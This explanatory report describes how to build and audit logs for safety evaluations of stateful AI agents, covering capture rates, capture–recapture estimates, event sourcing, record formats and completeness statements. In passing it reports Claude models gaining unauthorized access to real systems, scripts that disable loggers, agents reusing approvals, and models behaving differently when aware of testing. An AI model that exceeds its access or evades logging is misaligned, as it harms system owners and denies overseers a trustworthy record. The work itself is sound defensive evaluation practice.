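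The evaluator should keep the two figures separate, because the combined figure of 72 out of 120 (60%) reflects only how many test writes went through each path, not how a model divides its own changes between them.

The test writes have to arrive at a realistic speed. In the autopilot tests by Bansal and colleagues, Linux Audit would have had a perfect result in a trial at only 100 control loops a second. Jiang and colleagues compared the number of events they generated with the number recorded. On one 32-core virtual machine, the recorder LTTng lost 71.9% of the generated events. Linux Audit lost nearly all events once their generator reached 1% of its top speed.

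Who designs the tests also matters. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing agents in software that changes during a task, along with checks on the records of each run. On insurance tasks, the checks caught 16 of 19 corrupted records that the team had made. The team then had a Gemini agent design and generate new cases from the rules and sample records, without access to the checking code. The checks caught 14 of the agent's 20 corrupted insurance records and 11 of its 19 from a clinic-booking task. They accepted 12 of these 39 corrupted records as clean, and also rejected 3 of 16 valid records.

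Kadu and colleagues dispute the expected verdict in 19 of the Gemini agent's cases, so these counts don't give a firm detection rate. In another set, a GPT-6 chat designed the cases from the rules and the team implemented them, and the checks accepted none of the 26 corrupted records as clean. Still, the uneven results are a good reason to have someone who didn't build the logger choose the test writes. The valid records are just as necessary, because a checker that rejected everything would catch every corruption. Testing during development also exposed 11 defects, seven of which had already affected records with a model's score.

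An evaluator can't make test writes through a path that nobody listed or on a model provider's servers. Real changes may also differ from test writes, for example if a hostile script disables the logger first. Because the test text can influence the agent, the evaluator should make these writes in separate runs that don't count toward the safety figures.

### Record numbers and markers

If a log's records are numbered, an evaluator can detect some losses without any test writes. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which a single process writes the agent's log and numbers each record, so a gap in the numbers reveals a lost record. But other parts of the harness send their events to this process through a queue, and an event lost in the queue would leave no gap unless the sender had already numbered it.

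Separate counters would also help with the tracing software discussed in *WOOTdroid* (2026), a study of recording on Android phones. Each processor core has its own buffer, in which new events can silently overwrite the oldest. If the events in each buffer were numbered, an evaluator could tell where events were missing, but not what they contained.

Numbering the records doesn't reveal a missing end, since a log that stops at record 180 looks the same whether the run ended there or someone deleted the rest. Chen and colleagues tested their checker on logs in which they had deleted, duplicated, swapped or altered records, or cut off the end. The checker rejected all 1,332 damaged logs when it had a separately stored marker of each log's true end, but without the marker it accepted all 144 logs that had been cut off after a complete step. As with the latest hash in a hash chain, the evaluator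 has to keep the marker where the agent can't reach it. *Traceable World State* (2026), which tests an event log for robots, reports detecting all nine of its injected faults, including a wrong number and a missing file, but none of the nine was a log cut short.

Markers can also show where a phase begins and ends. Nian and colleagues point out that their phase coverage doesn't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that entry and exit markers might solve this. If a harness logs the start of a compaction but not the end, either the compaction failed or a record is missing. If both markers are absent, the evaluator still can't tell whether a compaction happened. A harness could reduce this uncertainty by logging a count of compactions after every turn, even when it is zero, so that a missing count would mean "unknown" rather than "none".

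Sometimes the recorded events imply that another is missing. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a procedure for getting an Italian residence permit. If the log shows that someone presented an identity certificate but not that they obtained one, a record must be missing, assuming the person followed the procedure. The paper calls such a log conditionally compliant, because it fits the rules only if certain unrecorded events took place. Its method also marks each activity as always, possibly or never observable, and rules out assuming a missing event of a kind that the system always logs.

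An evaluator can compare each read in the log with the last logged write to the same file. Although an agent's choices follow no fixed procedure, a file should contain whatever the last write put there. Suppose the log shows a write of $100 to preferences.md and later a read that returned $1,000. If both entries are accurate, an unlogged change occurred in between. If the harness always logs the memory tool, the evaluator can rule that tool out and look for a script or a person. This comparison can also find a change that someone later undid, provided the agent read the file while the change was in place.

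### Comparing two recorders

With two recorders on the same run, an evaluator can estimate how many changes both of them missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals by marking some and seeing how many turn up again in a later catch. Suppose recorder A captures 40 changes and recorder B captures 30, and 24 of these are the same:

| | Captured by B | Missed by B |
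|---|---|---|
| **Captured by A** | 24 | 16 |
| **Missed by A** | 6 | Unknown |

B captured 24 of A's 40 changes, or 60%. If B also captured 60% of the changes that A missed, then B's 30 changes are 60% of the total:

N = (40 × 30)/24 = 50

Together the recorders captured 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 of an estimated 50 changes, so about 4 appear in neither log. The estimated capture rates are 80% for A, 60% for B and 92% for the two combined.

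Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many cases a disease register misses. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a slightly different formula, which gives (41 × 31)/25 − 1 ≈ 49.8 here. With counts this small, a standard 95% interval for the total extends to about 55, so both recorders could have missed as many as nine changes.

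The evaluator also has to match the records correctly. ProvMark's results show that recorders can represent the same renamed file in very different ways. If the evaluator failed to match 4 of the 24 shared changes, the estimated total would rise to 60 changes, 10 of them missed.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes the recorders miss changes independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 changes while the machine is quiet and 100 while it is busy, and each recorder captures 90% of the quiet ones but only 10% of the busy ones. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, the counts come out like this:

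| | Captured by A | Captured by B | Captured by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Busy | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Combined | 100 | 100 | 82 | 122 | 200 |

The evaluator would conclude from the combined counts that both recorders missed about 4 changes, when they missed 82. Separate estimates for quiet and busy periods fix the error in this example, but only because the evaluator knows what the recorders have in common. No such correction works for changes that neither recorder can capture. If scripts had made 50 more changes in a folder that A and B both ignore, the counts would be the same.

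*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) studies the same arithmetic for AI agents that select items for a person to check. It proves that the estimated number of items every agent missed is a lower bound, provided that one agent finding an item doesn't make another agent less likely to find it. In the example with 50 changes, the evaluator should therefore report that at least 4 were missed, apart from sampling error. The condition fails if the recorders tend to capture different kinds of change. For example, a harness logger that mostly captures memory-tool calls and a kernel recorder that mostly captures scripts would have few changes in common, and the estimate would be too high.

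An evaluator can't tell from the logs of two recorders alone whether the recorders are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease statistics, recommends at least three sources for this reason. According to the review, its main hospital database probably shares cases with the other sources more often than chance would produce, because the doctors who code the diagnoses often also report to those sources. Two recorders that get their events from the same hook would be dependent in a similar way.

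With only one recorder, an evaluator can still estimate how many kinds of event are missing from the log. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies a formula from ecology, the Chao1 estimator, to event logs. In its basic form, the formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds seen, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. For a log with 12 kinds of write, four seen once and two seen twice, the estimate would be 12 + 16/4 = 16 kinds. The formula assumes that every kind would eventually appear in the log, so it doesn't account for write paths that the logger doesn't cover.

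Chang and Zhang conclude that, without assumptions about a group of agents, the only way to find out how much they all missed is to check a random sample of what none of them selected. For an agent's log, the evaluator could take complete snapshots before and after randomly chosen tool calls, then check those for which no recorder reported a change. Suppose a run has 1,000 tool calls and the recorders report changes in 200. By Chang and Zhang's calculation, checking 192 of the other 800 is enough to estimate the share of all calls with a missed change to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of recorders. The sample can catch a script's edit in a folder that every recorder ignores, if the snapshots include that folder.

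## What should a harness record, and what does it cost?

The harness has to collect data while the agent is running, because data missing from the log usually no longer exists after the run. The failures described so far suggest seven requirements, some from published proposals and others inferred from the evidence.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A declared list of write paths | The evaluator treats an unmonitored path, such as a shell script, as one where nothing changed | Wu, Zhang and colleagues propose a list of the records due. Applying it to write paths is an inference. |
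| Configuration and model identity, as executed | The evaluator reports settings that the agent didn't run with | Shah and Kathrotia propose hashing the rule files and tool descriptions that the harness loads. Checking other settings from inside the running system is an inference. |
| Snapshots at the start and end of every session | A script's edit or a leftover note goes unnoticed | Inferred from replay tests and from benchmarks that compare files before and after a run |
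| The value before and after every write, with read-back | A tool reports a write that it didn't make, or stores something different | Inferred |
| Links from each stored text to its sources | A stranger's text passes for the user's instruction | Published, by Shah and Kathrotia among others |
| A log store that the agent can't modify | The agent, or a script it runs, deletes or changes entries | Published, by Shah and Kathrotia among others |
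| An explicit mark for state that nobody could observe | An empty field passes for "no change" | Shah and Kathrotia propose a flag for hidden server caches. Extending it to all other state is an inference. |

Intended settings can differ from actual ones in ways that affect safety. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, tested without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. A log of the intended settings would not have revealed this. A harness can check for such errors by trying to open an outside connection from inside the sandbox before each run and logging the result.

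Read-back means reading a stored value after a write to check what the store holds. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent could call the cabin-upgrade tool correctly and still leave the booking in the wrong state, so a tool's report of success isn't enough. The harness should read the value the same way the agent will later, since Claude Code, for example, leaves out parts of some files when it loads them. The read must also leave the store unchanged, which rules out an ordinary query to a memory that updates its importance scores at every retrieval.

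Shah and Kathrotia keep the log and the list of active approvals in a store that only the harness can write to. They cite a study in which an agent could use one approval several times after a retry or a crash. A rollback could erase the count of uses if it were kept in the transcript. Their design assumes that the harness is sound and that its operator can't rewrite the store. An outside auditor who doesn't trust the operator would also need signed records or a separate copy of the latest hash.

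### A common record format

Shah and Kathrotia propose one type of record for all eight transfers between an agent's stores. It has six groups of fields:

- (i) The type of transfer, the step, the session, the hash of the previous record, and a timestamp from the harness.
- (ii) The component that acted (harness, model, sub-agent or user), the person or organization responsible, and the authorization in force, including any approval and how often the agent has used it.
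- (iii) An identifier, a content hash and two labels for each piece of input. The integrity label describes how far to trust the source, and the confidentiality label describes how sensitive the content is.
- (iv) The same information for each piece of output, with pointers to full transcripts and to the prompts and outputs of any model-based checks.
- (v) The checks and their results, each marked as deterministic or model-based, along with the user's rules in force and details specific to the transfer.
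- (vi) For actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the environment, transcript and memory snapshots, tied to the server's cache and session, or a flag if the server hides its cache.

In the earlier example, the assistant saved the user's $100 spending limit to preferences.md on Monday. The record of that write could look like this (the values are invented and the hashes shortened):

```
(i)    transfer: memory write     step: 14     session: monday-1
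       previous record: 7c1e...   time: 2026-11-02T09:15:00
(ii)   component: model           responsible: the user
       authorization: may write to preferences.md; no approval needed
(iii)  input: user message 3      hash: 5b0a...
       integrity: trusted         confidentiality: private
(iv)   output: preferences.md, version 1     hash: e41d...
       integrity: trusted         confidentiality: private
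       authority: user instruction
       full transcript: pointer and hash
(v)    source check: passed (deterministic)
       authority label: assigned by a model; prompt and output saved
       rule in force: ask before spending more than $100
(vi)   not applicable

added  value before: no file
       value read back: "Ask before spending more than $100"
```

Shah and Kathrotia's format doesn't include the last two lines. Without them, the evaluator would have to find the stored text elsewhere, because the output field holds only the text's hash.

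The harness would record Tuesday's edit only as an action containing the shell command. But the end-of-session snapshot would contain a version of preferences.md whose hash matched no logged write, so the evaluator would know to look through the actions for the missing change.

A harness produces these records by passing each transfer through a wrapper, which is code that writes the record and runs the checks before the change takes effect. Shah and Kathrotia suggest adding the wrappers to an existing harness in four steps: actions and approvals, then source labels and links, then compaction and consolidation, then rollback and the inference server. Anyone evaluating a stateful agent would need at least the first two steps, since the first alone produces little more than a log of tool calls with approvals.

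### Event sourcing

An agent can normally act on a change even if nothing logged it. In event sourcing, a method from software engineering, the system instead records every change as a permanent event in an append-only log and works out the current state from those events (*ESAA*, 2026). In *ESAA*'s design for coding agents, the model can only propose changes, and a deterministic program validates and applies them.

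If S₀ is the starting state, e₁ to eₙ are the logged events, and f is the rule for applying one event, then

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

The state therefore depends only on the starting state and the log, and a change without an event can't take effect. If the harness kept the spending limit this way, Monday's event would set it to $100. The script could still overwrite preferences.md on Tuesday, but on Wednesday the harness would calculate a limit of $100 from the log and ask the user about the $600 ticket. It could also detect the edit by comparing the file with the calculated value.

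*The Log is the Agent* (2026) applies the method to configuration as well as memory. Its log includes the agent's rules, changes to those rules, and the available tools. It also stores model and tool responses, so a replay makes no new model calls. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) uses event sourcing for a conversation history shared by different coding agents, and treats search indexes as views derived from the events.

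The guarantee covers only state that the harness calculates from the log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a toolkit that logs all of an agent's interactions as events but updates a few fields directly. One is the confirmation policy, which governs when the agent must ask before acting. The toolkit has an event type for reporting changes to such fields, but if the field itself controls the agent, a change could take effect even if the event was missing.

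Project files are harder to protect. Compilers and tests read them from disk, so a script's edit can affect the next command. The harness could rebuild the folder from the log before every command, but that would erase useful output from earlier commands unless the harness had logged it first. Logging that output would require a file-level recorder or frequent snapshots anyway.

Event sourcing also can't guarantee a complete record of effects on outside services. *L3M* points out that sending a request and recording its result are separate operations, so a crash between them could leave an email sent but its result unrecorded. Because L3M stores its decision before it starts an activity, the log would still contain the decision to send the email. The harness then has to check the email's status with the service or repeat the request. Repeating it is safe only if the service recognizes the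 duplicate and doesn't send a second email. Until the harness confirms the result, the log should mark it as unknown.

### Runs with missing records

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, give three options for incomplete logs: exclude them, fill in the missing values, or continue with incomplete data. They say the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. They excluded incomplete runs in their example, which checked whether a cybersecurity evaluation worked properly. Doing the same when calculating a safety rate could remove runs in which an attack disabled the logger.

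The following rules are an inference from the earlier arithmetic about missing records:

| Situation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A fault that the agent couldn't have caused interrupted the run | Void the run, repeat it, and report how many runs were void |
| The record has a gap but also shows an unsafe action | Count the run as unsafe |
| The record shows nothing unsafe, but the gap could hide something | Count the run as undetermined and report bounds |
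| The gap affects only data that the safety question doesn't need | Score the run normally and disclose the gap |
| The harness did not monitor a write path in any run | Limit the claim to the paths it monitored |

The evaluator should decide which faults justify voiding a run before looking at any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to void a run with an unwelcome result and repeat it until the result looks better. If the agent keeps its memory into the next session, a fresh snapshot at the start of that session shows what the memory contains, but not how any unrecorded change got there.

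Suppose a power cut at the data center interrupts four runs, and the evaluator voids and repeats them. Of the 200 completed runs, eight have gaps in their records. Two of these eight also contain a recorded unsafe action, so they count as unsafe, and the other six are undetermined. Including those two, 14 runs are unsafe, so the share of unsafe runs is between 7% (14/200) and 10% (20/200).

Excluding all eight runs with gaps would leave 12 unsafe runs out of 192, or 6.25%. That is below the lowest possible unsafe rate for the full set, because it also discards two runs that the evaluator knows were unsafe.

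Filling in missing values requires an assumption about why they are missing. For instance, dividing an observed rate by a measured capture rate assumes that the harness records the agent's changes as reliably as it records test writes. An evaluator can report such an estimate and its assumption next to the bounds.

### A completeness statement

A reader can't judge a safety figure without knowing what the evaluator was able to record. A short statement next to the figure could supply this information. Here is an invented example, continuing the one above:

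> The agent made an unauthorized purchase in 14 of 200 runs (7%). Another 6 runs were undetermined, so the rate could be as high as 10%. The evaluator voided and repeated 4 other runs after a power cut. Every run started from the same snapshot and had two sessions with shared memory. The hash-chained log, held on a separate server, contains the model version returned by the provider, the instructions loaded and the network access available. The harness monitored the memory tool, shell commands, compaction and settings. In separate trials, it captured 60 of 60 test writes through the memory tool, 57 of 60 through shell scripts, and 30 of 30 through each of the other paths. Replaying the log reproduced the final snapshot in 192 of 200 runs. The evaluator could not observe the provider's cache or unannounced changes to the model.

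OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the harness, tools and budget they used. For a controlled comparison between two systems, it also asks for the scoring method and known limitations. The completeness statement adds measurements of one limitation, the changes the log could have missed.

The Auditability Card, proposed by Nian and colleagues, has a similar purpose. It consists of six questions about an agent system. They illustrate it with AEGIS, the logger and pre-execution checker that several of them helped to build:

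| Question on the card | Answer for AEGIS | Counterpart in the completeness statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their arguments, outputs, times and policy decisions | Write paths and measured capture rates |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation | Session boundaries and compaction |
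| Which policies can software check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored next to the call | None |
| Which chain of responsibility can it show? | The immediate actor and session, but only part of the chain behind them | None |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain | The type of log and where it is kept |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Void and undetermined runs, and the bounds |

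The card describes a system, so a single card could accompany every test of AEGIS. The completeness statement covers a particular set of runs, since the capture rate might differ between a quiet test and a busy one. Nian and colleagues also suggest that agent frameworks generate part of the card automatically from their configuration. This would make the card easy to adopt, but it could then list a setting that never took effect. The card also covers policies and responsibility, which the completeness statement leaves out, so an evaluator could usefully publish both.

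Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on November 13, 2026, gives broader guidance on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations. It describes a safety evaluation as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Such an evaluation essentially tests whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. For a stateful agent, that input includes the user's message and whatever the harness loaded from memory and settings. The completeness statement describes how well the evaluator knew what the harness loaded.

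Anthropic also says that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. This comparison would need a completeness statement for each model, since the capture rate may differ between them.

### The cost of recording

Short records are cheap to produce. Shah and Kathrotia ran each of their eight wrappers 2,500 times, using only checks that don't call a model:

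| Transfer, slowest first | Average record (bytes) | Median time (microseconds) | 99th percentile (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | 530 | 81.6 | 150.2 |
| Action | 711 | 22.1 | 58.9 |
| Observation | 421 | 16.0 | 58.8 |
| Delegation | 530 | 15.3 | 23.3 |
| Consolidation | 520 | 15.3 | 75.1 |
| Memory write | 504 | 15.2 | 39.0 |
| Rollback | 479 | 14.9 | 52.5 |
| Context assembly | 499 | 12.5 | 23.9 |

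Compaction is slowest because the wrapper compares identifiers, such as file names, in the old and new text. Even if every transfer took as long as the median compaction, 1,000 transfers would add less than a tenth of a second to a run. Their records, at an average of 524 bytes each, would take up about half a megabyte. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte of records.

These figures cover short records of mostly identifiers, hashes and labels. Storing the full texts, taking snapshots and reading values back would add overhead that depends on how much state the agent has. Event logs can be fast too. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* reports that saving an event takes less than a millisecond.

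Checking a tool call before it runs takes longer. AEGIS extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, and applies policies. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, about 100 times the median for the compaction wrapper. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so this delay is relatively short, and 100 calls would add less than a second. An evaluator who wants only a record can skip these checks.

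Screenshots take up far more space. A harness can often retrieve a command's output again, but it can't return to a screen that has since changed, so it has to keep the original image. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for 1,000 transfers would need hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. Keeping only the relevant part of each image, or only the differences between images, would save space but could discard details that matter later.

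Some checks need a model. A fixed program can find that a file name is missing from a summary, but detecting that a paraphrase has weakened a user's rule may require a model. Each such check adds a model call, and Shah and Kathrotia say that nobody has measured the cost or detection rate of these checks on real failures. The model also has to read untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. An evaluator who doesn't need to block anything can save the texts and run these checks after the test, so they don't slow the agent down.

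### Objections to full recording

Evaluators can test for some harms by checking the final state of the environment, without most of the log. For example, if the agent starts from a clean state and the database shows whether it deleted a customer's booking, a full history adds little to a test for that deletion. But the final state doesn't show whether the agent read a confidential file, or made a harmful change and later undid it.

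The final state also gives little help in finding the cause. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents whose software repairs passed functional tests but left the software vulnerable. The mistake rarely began at the step where the agent edited the code, and judges agreed least about its origin when the trace kept only the final file. For an agent with memory, the cause might be in a session several days earlier.

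Full logs can threaten privacy, because agents handle emails, medical records and passwords. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organizations to minimize the personal data they hold. They suggest recording selectively, removing personal details and encrypting the rest, but haven't established which of these methods preserves enough detail for an audit.

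Shah and Kathrotia keep identifiers and hashes in the log and put the sensitive text in a separate encrypted or access-controlled store. They also suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone could discover a spending limit by hashing every likely value and checking for a match. An evaluator could delete a sensitive text without breaking the hash chain, but could no longer check what it contained. Safety tests can avoid much of the privacy problem by using invented users and data, but companies that monitor agents in real use can't.

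Recording may also change how the agent behaves, especially if the model realizes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. This doesn't show that logging caused the awareness, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

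Test software can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in the AgentHarm benchmark contained a file path with the word "benchmark" in it. Researchers discovered only later that this had revealed the evaluation to the model. A harness should therefore keep its log files, file names and error messages out of the agent's view. To check whether recording still affects the agent, an evaluator can compare matched runs with light and heavy recording, using outcomes that both capture equally well.

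A recorder that can also block actions poses a larger risk. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, AEGIS flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. If every flag blocked a call and errors were independent, an agent that made 100 similar calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰). Evaluators should record the blocking system's decisions without enforcing them, unless they are testing that system itself.

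Companies that host models don't let evaluators inspect everything on their servers, so a record of a hosted agent will usually have gaps. Shah and Kathrotia's flag at least marks a hidden cache as a gap. If the harness can't resend the prompt after a rollback without relying on stored server state, it can add new text to the beginning of the prompt so that the server can't reuse its old cache.

None of this shows whether the provider has changed the model. An evaluator can send the same control prompts before and after the test, and a large shift in the answers would suggest a change. Similar answers wouldn't rule out a change, because outputs vary and the prompts might not test the behavior that changed. If a safety claim depends on the state of the server, the evaluator needs the provider's records or an open-weight model on a server the evaluator controls.
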